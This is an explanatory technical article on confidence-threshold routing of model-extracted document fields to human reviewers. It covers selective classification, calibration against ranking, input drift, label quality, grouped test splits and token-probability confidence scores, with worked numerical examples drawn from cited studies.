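# Routing model outputs to humans by confidence threshold when inputs drift

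## How a confidence threshold divides work between a model and people

Organisations that process invoices, forms and handwritten records can use a language model, or a vision-language model that takes the page image as input, to turn each page into database entries. Most entries are correct but some are not, and a confidence threshold determines which ones a person should check. Each entry has a confidence score, a number meant to estimate how likely it is to be correct. Entries whose scores reach the threshold are accepted automatically, and people handle the rest. People choose the threshold using past documents with known answers, so its usefulness depends on later documents resembling those. Drift means that later documents no longer resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

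### From page to decision

*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) describes a pipeline of this type from the Singaporean bank OCBC. According to the paper, manual checking of extracted values is still the largest part of the cost of each document in most financial institutions. But the bank cannot rely on the model alone, because a single misread account number that passes unchecked is a serious error.

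The model receives a page image and a list of fields, such as supplier name, invoice date and total. It returns a value for each field along with its stated confidence, a score it writes as part of the answer. Other software then computes a better score from other evidence, including how legible the print is and whether a second model reads the same value. A gate compares that score with the threshold. Values scoring at or above the threshold are accepted without review (accepted cases), and the rest go to a reviewer (deferred cases), who can confirm, correct or escalate them. The threshold is set beforehand on a calibration set of labelled cases kept apart from those used for training and testing.

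The effect of a threshold depends on whether it applies to single fields or whole pages. If a page has ten fields and each is independently right 99% of the time, the whole page is right only about 90% of the time. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (2026) describes a system that accounts for this by giving each page the lowest confidence score among its fields and requiring 0.99. Acceptance also means less there than at the bank, because staff review every draft and the score only determines how much review a page gets.

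### The reject option

The idea is much older than language models. C. K. Chow worked on character recognition with a "reject" answer in 1957, and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error rate and the reject rate. The rule is now usually stated with a penalty of 1 for an error and a smaller penalty for a rejection. The system should reject a case whenever the probability that its best answer is wrong exceeds the penalty for rejecting. This requires the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

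El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name "selective classification" and asked what a system can achieve without knowing those probabilities. They treated the problem as a trade-off between how many cases a system accepts and how often it errs on them. They showed that for some quite simple families of classifiers, a learner that must never err has to reject every case on some data.

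*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) extended the approach to deep networks. Its procedure takes a trained network, a confidence score and an error limit chosen by the user, then uses a labelled sample to find a threshold that meets the limit with high probability. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, about 78% of the images met the threshold for a 1% error limit. The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the labelled sample, which is no longer true when inputs drift.

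### Coverage and the errors that get through

Suppose a model reads 10,000 fields and gets 9,000 right. Of these readings, 7,000 meet the confidence threshold and are accepted, including 70 that are wrong. People review the other 3,000, of which 930 are wrong and 2,070 are already right.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 6,930 | 70 | 7,000 |
| Deferred | 2,070 | 930 | 3,000 |
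| All fields | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Two quantities describe the result:

coverage = accepted cases / all cases = 7,000 / 10,000 = 70%

accepted-case error rate = wrong accepted cases / accepted cases = 70 / 7,000 = 1%

Researchers call the second one, the 1% error rate among accepted values, selective risk. The deferred values include 930 of the 1,000 errors, so 31% of what reviewers see is wrong, compared with 10% of all fields. Reviewers also read 2,070 values that were already correct. If they corrected every error they saw, 70 wrong values would remain among the 10,000, or 0.7%. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls this 0.7% the generalized risk. It is easy to confuse with selective risk, but it is the chance that any value entering the pipeline, accepted or deferred, becomes an undetected error.

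Raising the threshold can never increase coverage. It usually lowers the accepted-case error rate, but Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, points out that this is not guaranteed. Suppose 50 of the 70 accepted errors come from one supplier's form, on which the model always mistakes the delivery date for the invoice date, with very high scores. A stricter threshold that accepted only the 1,000 highest-scoring fields, including those 50, would raise the error rate from 1% to 5%.

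### A limit on what any score can do

Accepted accuracy means little without the coverage that goes with it, because there is a ceiling on the two together. The fields that are both accepted and correct are a subset of the correct fields. Dividing both counts by the total number of fields gives

coverage × accepted accuracy ≤ overall accuracy.

In the example, coverage times accepted accuracy is 0.70 × 0.99 = 0.693, below the overall accuracy of 0.90. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) use the same limit as a benchmark in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* A perfect confidence score would rank every correct output above every wrong one, so accepted accuracy could stay at 100% until coverage reached the overall accuracy. Beyond that, it could be at most overall accuracy divided by coverage. Here, a perfect score could accept 9,000 fields without a mistake, but at 95%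 coverage at least 500 of the 9,500 accepted fields would be wrong, whatever the method.

This limit can be used to check published figures. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) reports 99.1% accuracy for invoice fields in the highest score band, 25.8 points above the accuracy across all fields, which is therefore 73.3%. That band can hold at most 74% of the fields. The same accuracy at 80% coverage would be impossible, since it would require 79.3% of all fields to be correct, more than the 73.3% that are.

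Real scores fall well short of the ceiling. Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, sorted IT support tickets into eight categories using, among other methods, a simple word-frequency classifier. On 9,567 test tickets it gave these results:

| Threshold | Coverage | Accepted-case error rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100.0% | 15.3% |
| 0.50 | 81.0% | 7.9% |
| 0.60 | 70.5% | 5.0% |
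| 0.70 | 60.1% | 3.2% |
| 0.80 | 48.7% | 1.8% |
| 0.90 | 33.7% | 0.6% |

With a perfect ranking of the same tickets, 84.7% could have been accepted without errors, but the actual classifier still made some errors when only a third were accepted.

### Calibration and ranking

There are two different senses in which a score can be good. The first is calibration: among outputs scored 0.9, about 90% are correct. The usual measure of how far scores depart from this is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the outputs into groups with similar scores, often ten groups of equal width, and take a weighted average of the gaps:

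ECE = Σ (share of outputs in group) × |accuracy in group − average score in group|

If all the outputs in a group score about 0.95 and 90% of them are correct, the group's gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05. The result depends on how the outputs are grouped. Scores that are too high on one document type and too low on another may also cancel out, so a small gap can hide both errors. Lonkar adds that scores must be calibrated for the unit the pipeline acts on, because a well-calibrated score for a piece of text does not automatically produce a well-calibrated score for the whole document.

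The second sense is ranking, or how well the scores place correct outputs above wrong ones. AUROC measures it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Scores can be well calibrated but rank fields poorly, or the reverse. If each of the same 10,000 fields gets a score of 0.90, the scores are perfectly calibrated, because 90% of the fields are correct, and ECE is zero. But the scores are useless for routing, because a threshold of 0.90 or below accepts every field and a higher one accepts none. AUROC is 0.5. If every correct field instead gets 0.30 and every wrong field gets 0.20, ECE is a poor 0.65, but a threshold of 0.25 accepts all 9,000 correct fields and none of the wrong ones.

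The first case occurs in practice. In one of Gupta's tests, the language model GPT-4o-mini assigned a confidence of 1.000 to every ticket but got 45.9% of them right. Recalibration, which maps old scores to new ones using labelled examples, changed every score to 0.480. ECE fell from 0.541 to 0.021, but AUROC stayed at 0.500 because every ticket still had the same score.

Most recalibration methods apply a rising function to the scores, and a strictly rising function preserves their order. At any given coverage, the pipeline therefore accepts the same cases and makes the same errors. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that better routing needs scores that reorder the cases, typically by drawing on more information about each one. Geifman and El-Yaniv had already noted that a score used for rejection only has to rank the cases. Calibration becomes important when someone derives the threshold from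 the meaning of the score, for instance by working out from costs that a field is worth accepting only if it is at least 80% likely to be correct.

Researchers often compare confidence scores without fixing a threshold by using AURC, the area under the curve that plots the error rate on accepted cases against coverage, where lower is better. Unlike AUROC, AURC depends on the model's overall accuracy as well as on ranking, so it should be compared with the values for perfect and random rankings at the same accuracy. For a model that is right 90% of the time, a perfect ranking gives an AURC of about 0.005 and a random one gives 0.1.

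Traub and colleagues criticise AURC for how heavily it weights errors with very high scores. Such an error counts at every level of coverage, including the low levels where it makes up much of the accepted set. With 10,000 fields, one error at the very top of the ranking adds about 14 times as much to AURC as one halfway down. Their alternative averages the generalized risk instead, which reduces the ratio to about two. Whether 14 is excessive probably depends on the application, but a few confident mistakes can determine which of two scores looks better under AURC.

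### Kinds of drift

All of these quantities describe a particular population of documents. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) formally redefines coverage and selective risk over the shifted population. It also distinguishes among errors on familiar inputs, errors on changed inputs, and errors on cases whose true label is not among the available options. For documents, it helps to divide the changed inputs further and to add a kind of drift that does not change the inputs.

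The most visible change is a new page type or layout, as when a supplier moves the total to the top of its invoice or a pipeline built for invoices starts receiving receipts. A page can also look different while its design stays the same, for example when another clerk fills it in by hand or someone photographs it with a phone instead of scanning it on a flatbed.

A change in the mix of familiar cases is harder to detect because no individual page looks new. Suppose 8,000 of the original 10,000 fields are printed and 2,000 are handwritten. The threshold accepts 6,400 printed fields with 32 errors and 600 handwritten fields with 38 errors, which gives the original totals of 7,000 accepted and 70 wrong. If half of the next 10,000 fields are handwritten and the model's performance on each kind stays the same, the threshold accepts 4,000 printed fields with 20 errors and 1,500 handwritten fields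 with 95 errors. Coverage drops from 70% to 55%, and the error rate among accepted fields roughly doubles, from 1% to 2.1%.

Some cases fit no listed option. A classifier that must choose between "invoice", "receipt" and "bank statement" will be wrong about a delivery note whatever it answers, so the only good outcome is a score low enough to defer the page to a person. Extraction has a similar problem. Kumar observes that a model asked to fill a given field tends to produce a value even when the page contains none.

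Finally, the rule for what is correct may change. If the accounts department decides that "total" now means the amount before tax, an answer that used to be right becomes wrong. The page, the output and the score can all stay the same, so a score computed from the page alone cannot reflect the change.

### Shifted scores and lost ranking

Whatever its source, drift can break a threshold in two ways, and they call for different repairs.

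In the first case, the scores move but keep their order. Suppose a model reads 10,000 fields from unfamiliar forms and gets 8,000 right, and suppose for simplicity that every correct field still scores above every wrong one. If all the scores have risen, the old threshold might accept 9,000 fields, of which 1,000 must be wrong, an error rate of 11%. If the scores have fallen, it might accept only 2,000 fields, all correct, and send the other 8,000 to reviewers. Either way, a good threshold exists, and a labelled sample of the new forms is enough to find it or to recalibrate the scores so that the old threshold works again.

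In the second case, the scores no longer rank fields by how likely they are to be correct. Suppose the scores on the new forms are unrelated to correctness. The pipeline might still accept 7,000 fields, so coverage would look normal, but about 1,400 of them would be wrong. Raising the threshold until only 1,000 pass would leave about 200 wrong, which is still 20%. Changing the threshold doesn't lower the error rate, and neither does recalibrating the scores with an increasing function. The pipeline needs a different source of evidence about its errors, or people have to read every field.

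Most real cases presumably lie between these extremes. When Kumar applied a score trained on invoices to receipts, AUROC fell from 0.928 to 0.858 and recalibration cut ECE by 89%, so most of the ranking survived and much of the damage was to the scale. *VERDICT* (2026), which describes another system for scoring extracted fields, found that the signals that worked best on familiar documents did not reliably keep their advantage on new ones. Telling a ranking failure from a scale failure takes labelled examples from the new documents and measures of both ranking and calibration, because either failure can raise ECE.

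## Defining an error and building a test set that contains new inputs

A labelled sample of new documents can show whether a threshold still works, but the measured error rate also depends on how people define a case and a correct answer, and on which documents they include in the test. Each of these choices can change the error rate even when the model stays the same.

### The unit of decision

In the earlier example of a ten-field page with independent errors, the same model has an error rate of 1% per field and 9.6% per page (1 − 0.99^10 = 0.096). For 99% of pages to have no errors, each field would have to be right 99.9% of the time.

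Errors on real pages are rarely independent, since a blurred scan can spoil several fields at once. If errors always came five to a page, only 2% of pages would contain any. Without knowing how errors cluster, we can conclude only that between 90% and 99% of pages have no errors.

A pipeline often scores a page by its least certain field. A page cannot be more likely to be fully right than that field, so the lowest field score is a sensible way to rank pages. However, it can overstate the probability that the whole page is right. If all ten fields score a well-calibrated 0.99, the page also scores 0.99, but as few as 90% of such pages may be free of errors.

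The unit also affects averages. *VRDU* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) tested extraction models on political advertising forms, in which line items far outnumber every other kind of field. It used F1, which combines the share of returned values that are right with the share of printed values the model found. One model's F1 was 46.5 when every value counted equally and 87.6 when every field type counted equally. Lonkar similarly distinguishes averaging over fields from averaging over documents, which gives a long bank statement the same weight as a short one.

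### When two values count as the same

Exact string matching marks "$ 40,000" as wrong if the reference label is "40,000", and "July 1, 2022" as wrong if the label is "07/01/2022". Wang and colleagues avoid this by converting amounts to numbers and parsing dates before comparing them.

An overly strict rule distorts calibration as well as accuracy. If 1,000 fields all score 0.95 and 950 are right in substance, a rule that rejects 100 of those 950 for their formatting lowers measured accuracy to 85% and widens the calibration gap from zero to 0.10. Recalibration would then lower the scores to 0.85, and a threshold of 0.90 would send all 1,000 fields to reviewers unnecessarily.

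Matching rules that are too loose count some errors as correct. Jin and colleagues treat two amounts as equal if they differ by at most half a cent, and compare names and identifiers after removing accents, capitals and punctuation. For dates, they ignore the order of the numbers and accept a match if two of them agree. This handles mixed formats, but as written it also treats 15 April 2026 and 15 September 2026 as the same date. Their rule for amounts discards parentheses, which accountants use for negative numbers, so "(480.00)" matches "480.00". These cases may be rare on the invoices they tested, but if a bank copied the rules, its error rate for accepted cases would leave out such errors.

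Character error rate divides the number of inserted, deleted and substituted characters by the length of the reference text. It suits transcription better than routing. A 20-letter supplier name with three wrong letters has an error rate of 15% and is probably still recognisable, while misreading 1,250.00 as 7,250.00 changes the amount by 6,000 but has an error rate of only 12.5%.

### Faulty reference labels

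Reference labels also contain mistakes, which matter most among accepted cases because real errors are rare there. In the earlier example, 70 of 7,000 accepted fields were wrong. If 2% of the labels are faulty, about 139 of the 6,930 correct values will also look wrong, and the measured error rate will be 3% instead of 1%. Checking the roughly 209 disagreements against the page would correct most of this inflation. It would miss labels that repeat the model's own mistake, so a sample of the agreements also needs checking. Such labels are a particular danger when annotators correct the model's drafts instead of labeling the page from scratch.

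In *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework*, Al-azzawi, Barney and colleagues (2026) trained a handwriting recogniser and had people inspect the lines where it disagreed most with the label. Of the 50 most suspicious test lines from a set of historical Arabic manuscripts, 90% were faulty, with problems including wrong transcriptions, bad cropping, rotated images and stamps. Cleaning the datasets and retraining lowered the character error rate by up to 1.8 points, though some of that gain may come from better training data. The reviewers kept lines that were hard to read but correctly labelled. Removing them would have made the test easier than the actual work.

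Bad labels can also look like drift. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examined a widely used set of document images sorted by type. With the original labels, LayoutLMv3, a model that uses text, layout and image, was 11.1 points less accurate on a separate collection than on the dataset's own test pages. With corrected labels for training and testing, the difference was at most 0.3 points. Models that used only the image still lost 9.0 to 19.7 points on the new collection, so at least part of the drop was real.

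Sometimes the labels simply conflict. Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, studied short descriptions of purchases to which government buyers in two US states had assigned product codes. In the California data, 47.6% of rows had a description that appeared under more than one code. A classifier that sees only the description must answer the same way each time, so its accuracy cannot exceed

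ceiling = (1/N) × Σ (number of rows with that description's most common code),

where the sum runs over all distinct descriptions and N is the number of rows. The ceiling was 79.4% in California and 98.4% in Washington, where descriptions were much longer. If buyers coded one description one way seven times and another way three times, a calibrated score for the commoner code is 0.7, however good the model is.

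### Critical errors, blanks and illegible values

An overall error rate counts a misspelt street name and a missing minus sign equally. But if software reads a payroll payment of (480,000.00) as positive, the account balance is off by 960,000 even though every digit is right. Lonkar therefore counts a financial value as correct only if its sign, currency or unit, period and owner are also right, and sorts fields into five classes:

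| Class | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|
| C0 | Cosmetic |
| C1 | Minor, in descriptive text |
| C2 | Affects operations |
| C3 | Financially material, or confuses identities |
| C4 | Affects safety, compliance or legal duties |

The class depends on how the organisation uses the value. A date may be C2 in a search index and C4 if it sets a filing deadline.

Critical fields need their own error rate because easy fields can lower the overall rate enough to hide errors in the critical ones. If the 7,000 accepted fields include 1,000 amounts with 40 errors and 6,000 other values with 30, the overall rate is 1% but the rate for amounts is 4%. Lonkar proposes a separate limit for each critical kind of error, so that good results elsewhere cannot make up for exceeding it. The proposal is theoretical and has no test data behind it, but the arithmetic above is enough to show the problem.

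Blank fields also need explicit labels. Lonkar keeps absent, illegible, ambiguous and inapplicable values separate instead of recording them all as an empty string. If an invoice has no purchase order number, the right answer is "absent" and any number is an error. If the number is there but unreadable, the right answer is "illegible", and a plausible guess from context does not count as correct.

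*Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Gómez and Sánchez, 2026) tests two models on IDSEM, a set of synthetic Spanish invoices. The label files list 107 possible values for every invoice, but each template used in the study shows only 51 to 75 of them. Gómez and Sánchez listed the values that each template contains so that models would not lose marks for the others. This is fair, but a test limited to printed fields cannot count invented values, which they suspected the smaller model of producing.

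Counting correctly reported blanks can also make the error rate on printed values look lower than it is. If 3,000 of the 7,000 accepted fields are easy blanks, all 70 errors may fall on the remaining 4,000, which would make the error rate on printed values 1.75% rather than 1%.

### Keeping whole groups out of training

A random split puts pages from the same supplier into both the training and test sets, so a model can do well by remembering the supplier's form. Laatiri, Ratnamogan and colleagues found in *Information Redundancy and Biases in Public Document Information Extraction Benchmarks* (2023) that 75% of the test receipts in SROIE, a popular benchmark, shared a template with a training receipt. When they split the receipts again so that each business appeared in only one set, average F1 across 14 models fell from 94.3 to 85.6.

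The remedy is to assign each supplier, template, writer or place entirely to either the training set or the test set. This is established practice in some areas. *Chargrid* (2018) and *DocReader* (2021), for example, both describe invoice tests with no supplier in common between the two sets. Outsiders usually can't know which pages a general-purpose language model was trained on, but they can keep the test groups out of everything they control, including fine-tuning data, prompt examples, the calibration set and the data used to train any confidence score.

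Different splits test for different kinds of drift. Gupta trained the same type of language model under four of them:

| Split | Accuracy, California | Accuracy, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Random rows | 43.8% | 87.1% |
| Identical descriptions kept together | 40.4% | 83.0% |
| Later periods held out | 40.4% | 84.9% |
| Whole suppliers held out | 32.6% | 85.8% |

New suppliers were by far the hardest case in California but not in Washington, so it makes sense to choose the split that most resembles the expected change. Gupta also compared the benchmark with a commercial product. Reviewers at three organisations accepted 32.4% of the product's 1,084 suggestions for items with no earlier match. On the California data, a simple classifier had reached 31.9% on new descriptions and 56.0% on repeated ones. The similarity between 32.4% and 31.9% is encouraging, but Gupta owns the product, and acceptance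 rates differed by about nine percentage points between the organisations.

A model does not always perform much worse on an unseen template. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a model trained on 200 registration forms had an F1 of 90.5 on familiar templates and 77.3 on an unseen one. On advertising forms, the corresponding scores were 43.2 and 42.9. There were only three registration templates, so the larger drop was measured on a single form and may not generalise.

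For handwriting, the group may be a writer or a place, such as the whole village held out in the Bengali land-records study. Text can also repeat across pages. Al-azzawi and colleagues compared 140 pages of Persian handwriting, found only 37 without substantial textual overlap with another page, and took all their test pages from those 37. This keeps repeated text out of the test, but the same writer may still appear in both the training and test pages, since 47 people wrote the 140 pages.

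### Intervals for grouped pages

Pages from one source tend to fail together, so a hundred invoices on one template carry much less information than a hundred on different templates. *FormStruct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reading the structure of forms, has 1,100 test pages but only 11 test templates, so its sample size for questions about new templates is closer to 11.

A confidence interval can reflect this if one resamples whole groups. With suppliers as the groups, the procedure is:

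1. Draw as many suppliers as the test contains, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Pool all accepted cases from the drawn suppliers and compute the share that are wrong.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For example, a test might have 20 suppliers with 100 accepted fields each and 40 errors in total, an error rate of 2%. Treating the fields as independent gives an interval of about 1.4% to 2.6%. But if two suppliers account for 20 errors each, resampling suppliers gives 0% to 5%, because a draw can miss both or include them five times in total. Even this interval is rough, since the true rate can't be zero when errors have occurred, and only more suppliers would make it reliable. If the test contains no errors, every resample gives zero, so the method is useless and the sample-size bounds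 discussed later are a better tool.

### Public datasets

Šimsa, Šulc and colleagues (2023), in *DocILE Benchmark for Document Information Localization and Extraction*, published a layout label for every annotated document, which makes DocILE the most convenient real collection for testing new layouts. FATURA, which *Unsupervised Document and Template Clustering using Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) describes, is larger but synthetic. The main options differ in how much their test pages resemble their training pages:

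| Dataset | Contents | Templates shared by training and test pages |
|---|---|---|
| DocILE | 6,680 real invoices and similar documents in 1,152 layouts | 25% of test documents have unseen layouts, 25% have layouts with up to three earlier examples, 50% have more familiar ones |
| VRDU | 1,915 registration forms in 3 templates; 641 advertising forms in many | Separate tests for shared and unseen templates |
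| FATURA | 10,000 synthetic invoices in 50 templates | Nearly all under a random split; none if one splits by template |
| IDSEM | 75,000 synthetic electricity invoices in 9 templates | 3 of the 9 test templates are unseen, but test labels are not public |
| SROIE | About 1,000 receipts | 75% of test pages repeat a training template |
| FUNSD | 199 forms | 16% of test pages repeat a training template |
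| CORD | Photographed receipts | Little variety in templates, so overlap is likely |

DocILE also has limits. The labels of its official test set are not public, and only about 125 of the 500 documents in the validation set have unseen layouts. Its annotators skipped documents with handwritten key values. Its main metric measures whether a model located a value, regardless of whether it read the text correctly.

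Jin and colleagues kept their FATURA test documents apart from the 731 pages that served as examples of past layouts, but they describe splitting the dataset by document, not by template. FATURA has only 50 templates, so most test pages probably shared one with an example page. Datasets can also share a source. More than half of DocILE's annotated documents come from the same public files of political advertising as VRDU's advertising forms, so moving a threshold from one dataset to the other is a weaker test of drift than it appears.

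### What a test report must state

An accepted-case error rate is interpretable only if the report also gives:

- the unit of decision, and whether averages run over fields, pages or documents;
- the matching rule for each type of value;
- who made the labels, whether they saw the model's output, and how many labels someone rechecked;
- how absent, illegible and ambiguous values count, along with failed or malformed outputs;
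- the number of accepted cases, the number of those that are wrong, and coverage;
- the same counts for each class of critical error;
- which groups the split kept apart, and whether this applied to prompts and calibration as well as training;
- the number of independent groups, and an interval based on resampling them;
- separate results for familiar and unseen templates and, as *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) advises, for scan quality, handwriting, language and currency;
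- whether the threshold was fixed before anyone looked at the test results.

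## Stated confidence, token probabilities and repeated answers as signals

The easiest confidence scores to obtain come from the model that read the page. The model can write a score next to each value, the software running it can report the probability of each token, or the pipeline can repeat the same prompt several times and count how often the answers agree. None of these methods uses a second model or a separate check of the page, which limits the errors they can detect.

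### Stated confidence

A prompt can ask the model to state its confidence. Jin and colleagues told the model to return each field with its exact printed text and a confidence given as a whole number from 0 to 100. Kumar's prompt also described what different ranges of the scale should mean. This method works with any interface that returns text and adds a few tokens per field. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write.

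When models state their confidence, they tend to reuse a few round numbers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model gave only eight different confidence scores across the whole dataset, and more than half were exactly 95%, which left very few thresholds to choose from. One threshold rejected 23.6% of the sentences, with 97.9% accuracy on the rest. The next one up rejected 39.7%, with 98.7% accuracy on the rest. Reaching 98% would therefore have meant sending another 140 sentences, about a sixth of the dataset, to reviewers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern, and Gupta's ticket classifier stated 1.000 every time.

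Wrong answers often don't get lower scores than right ones, which makes coarse scores less useful. Jin and colleagues describe an invoice on which Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite confused the sender with the recipient and stated a confidence of 0.953. On another, it mistook the print time for the issue date and stated 0.943. In all four of their examples, the right and wrong values had nearly the same stated confidence, between 0.90 and 0.998. This is probably because the score is just more generated text, and ordinary training does not reward a model for matching it to its actual accuracy.

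If token probabilities are available, they can make the scores less coarse. A model that writes "95" also assigned some probability to other digits in each position. Merdjanovska and colleagues average over these:

score = Σ 10d × P(tens digit is d) + Σ d × P(units digit is d),

where each sum runs over the digits 0 to 9. If the tens digit was 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, it contributes 88. If the units digit was 5 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, it contributes 4.5, so the score is 92.5 instead of 95. The formula treats the two digits as independent, which is only approximately true. On the film reviews it produced 630 different scores, and reaching 98% accuracy now required rejecting 28.1% of the sentences instead of 39.7%. The ranking hardly improved, however. Average AUROC over four classification datasets rose from 0.661 to 0.670.

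### Who can get token probabilities

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can record these probabilities with almost no overhead. The system in the Bengali land-records study does this on an office workstation.

Published accounts conflict on whether commercial services return token probabilities. Kumar obtained them from OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o, including those of the five most likely tokens at each position. Merdjanovska and colleagues, writing two months later, list OpenAI, Anthropic's Claude and Amazon's model-hosting service Bedrock among the interfaces that do not return them. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI provides them for some models but not others. It therefore makes sense to send a test request to the exact model version before designing a pipeline around token probabilities,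 and again whenever the vendor replaces the model.

### Four ways to score a value

Most values consist of several tokens, so their probabilities have to become one score. Let p₁, p₂, …, pₙ be the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. Four common rules are:

- mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n
- product = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- minimum = the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ
- first token = p₁

Some researchers, including Kumar, average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. This gives the same ranking as the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n probabilities. *Functional Entropy* (2026) uses both the geometric mean and the minimum probability to score code written by models.

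Suppose a plot number is 48377 and the model writes 48317, with one token per digit and probabilities of 0.998, 0.995, 0.990, 0.620 and 0.997. The low value belongs to the misread fourth digit. On another page the ink is faint throughout. The model correctly writes 52604 there, with a probability of 0.91 for every digit. The four rules give:

| Rule | 48317 (wrong) | 52604 (correct) |
|---|---|---|
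| Mean | 0.920 | 0.910 |
| Product | 0.608 | 0.624 |
| Minimum | 0.620 | 0.910 |
| First token | 0.998 | 0.910 |

The mean token probability and the first token's probability are both higher for the wrong number than for the correct one, and a threshold of 0.90 on either would let the wrong number through. The product is slightly higher for the correct number, and only the minimum separates the two clearly.

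Length affects each rule differently. The mean can hide a doubtful token in a long value. If one token in a 20-token value has a probability of 0.62 and the other nineteen have 0.995, the mean is still 0.98. The product falls as values get longer, even when every token is likely, so 20 tokens at 0.99 each give only 0.82. The product is in principle the natural choice because it is the probability the model gave to the whole string, but it will score a long supplier name lower than an equally legible short number. The minimum also tends to fall with length, though more slowly. Because the rules score the same value differently, a threshold chosen for one can't be used for another.

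Classification can avoid the problem if each possible answer is a single token, such as A for "invoice" and B for "receipt", because the system then has only one probability to read. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, recommends this set-up and rescales the probabilities of the listed options so that they add to 1.

### First token or lowest token

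Two studies of document extraction disagree about which rule works. *Can You Trust the Confidence?* (2026) introduces ConfBench, a benchmark for confidence scores on documents, and tests seven vision-language models on it. It found that the first token's probability consistently beat both the mean and the margin, the gap between the likeliest token and the runner-up. In the Bengali land records the first token did badly, and the lowest token did well:

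| Bengali records | Exactly right | AUROC, lowest token | AUROC, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index page: record number | 95.0% | 0.961 | 0.599 |
| Index page: list of plot numbers | 90.9% | 0.956 | 0.641 |
| Index page: all fields together | 86.8% | 0.946 | 0.525 |
| Full record: record number | 91.7% | 0.969 | 0.885 |
| Full record: plot numbers, latest survey | 97.2% | 0.919 | 0.616 |
| Full record: owner's share | 97.6% | 0.921 | 0.894 |
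| Full record: owner details | 31.3% | 0.946 | 0.753 |

For whole index pages, the product's AUROC was 0.949, about the same as the minimum's, and the mean's was 0.927. So the direct conflict is over whether the first token beats the mean. ConfBench's main finding does not concern the minimum or the product, either of which might also do well on its documents.

The kind of error probably explains most of the difference. In a sample of 200 index pages, the model misread a single digit in 11 of the 12 wrong record numbers, and it was often not the first digit. If an error is equally likely in each position of a five-digit number, and the first token's probability perfectly separates first-digit errors from correct numbers but does no better than chance for errors in the other four digits, its AUROC would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. This is close to what the study found for record numbers.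 In a list of plot numbers, the first token covers only the start of the first number, so its probability provides even less information about the rest of the list.

*FCC Invoices Verified Augmented* (Islam, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) describes ConfBench's data as 75 real invoices for broadcast advertising, each in up to 18 artificially damaged versions. The fields include the names of the agency and the advertiser, payment terms, dates and several amounts. If a model gives the advertiser's name where it should give the agency's, it makes the mistake at the first token. After "National", the rest of "National Rifle Association" is easy to predict, so it gets high probabilities whether or not the name belongs in that field. Including those later tokens in an average only dilutes the signal from the first token. The same applies if the model copies the gross total into the field for the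 net amount.

The damage may also matter, because stains, shadows and bad photocopying can make a whole value hard to read, leaving the first token as doubtful as the others. The models also differ, since the Bengali system used one small model trained on about 130,000 pages of land records. Nobody has published a test that separates these explanations. The first token did much better on full Bengali records than on index pages, even for the same type of number (0.885 against 0.599), which suggests no rule is best for every field.

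All four rules use the same recorded probabilities, so comparing them requires nothing else except labelled examples. One can choose a rule separately for names, amounts and digit strings, preferably using examples from suppliers or writers absent from the calibration set. ConfBench provides limited evidence about new layouts because its 1,346 page sets come from only 75 original documents.

### High probabilities for wrong values

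A token probability measures how expected the text was, given the page and the text the model had already written. It can be high for a value that the page does not support. Kumar gives the example of text recognition software that turns a blurred amount into the wrong characters. A language model that copies those characters will assign them high probabilities.

*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, by Lee, Mohta and colleagues, tested seven systems on 1,706 documents containing deliberate misspellings and other alterations, and found that vision-language models often corrected imperfect text instead of transcribing it. If an invoice misspells a supplier's name, the correct spelling is the more probable output, but it is wrong for a pipeline that needs the printed text. For the same reason, a model may change an unusual reference number to a common one that it resembles.

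When a model reasons before it answers, the probabilities of the answer's tokens can hide its uncertainty. If it first writes that the total "must be 1,250.00" and then fills in the field, the field's tokens only repeat that figure. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, found that on mathematics problems the tokens of the final answer had probabilities close to 1 even when the reasoning was wrong. Scores that included the reasoning had a lower calibration error for every combination of model and dataset, although some differences were within the margin of error. If a pipeline uses the probabilities of the extracted values, this is a reason to have the model return those values without reasoning first.

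Another option is to ask a second question, whether the extracted value is correct, and use

P(True) = P("True") / (P("True") + P("False")).

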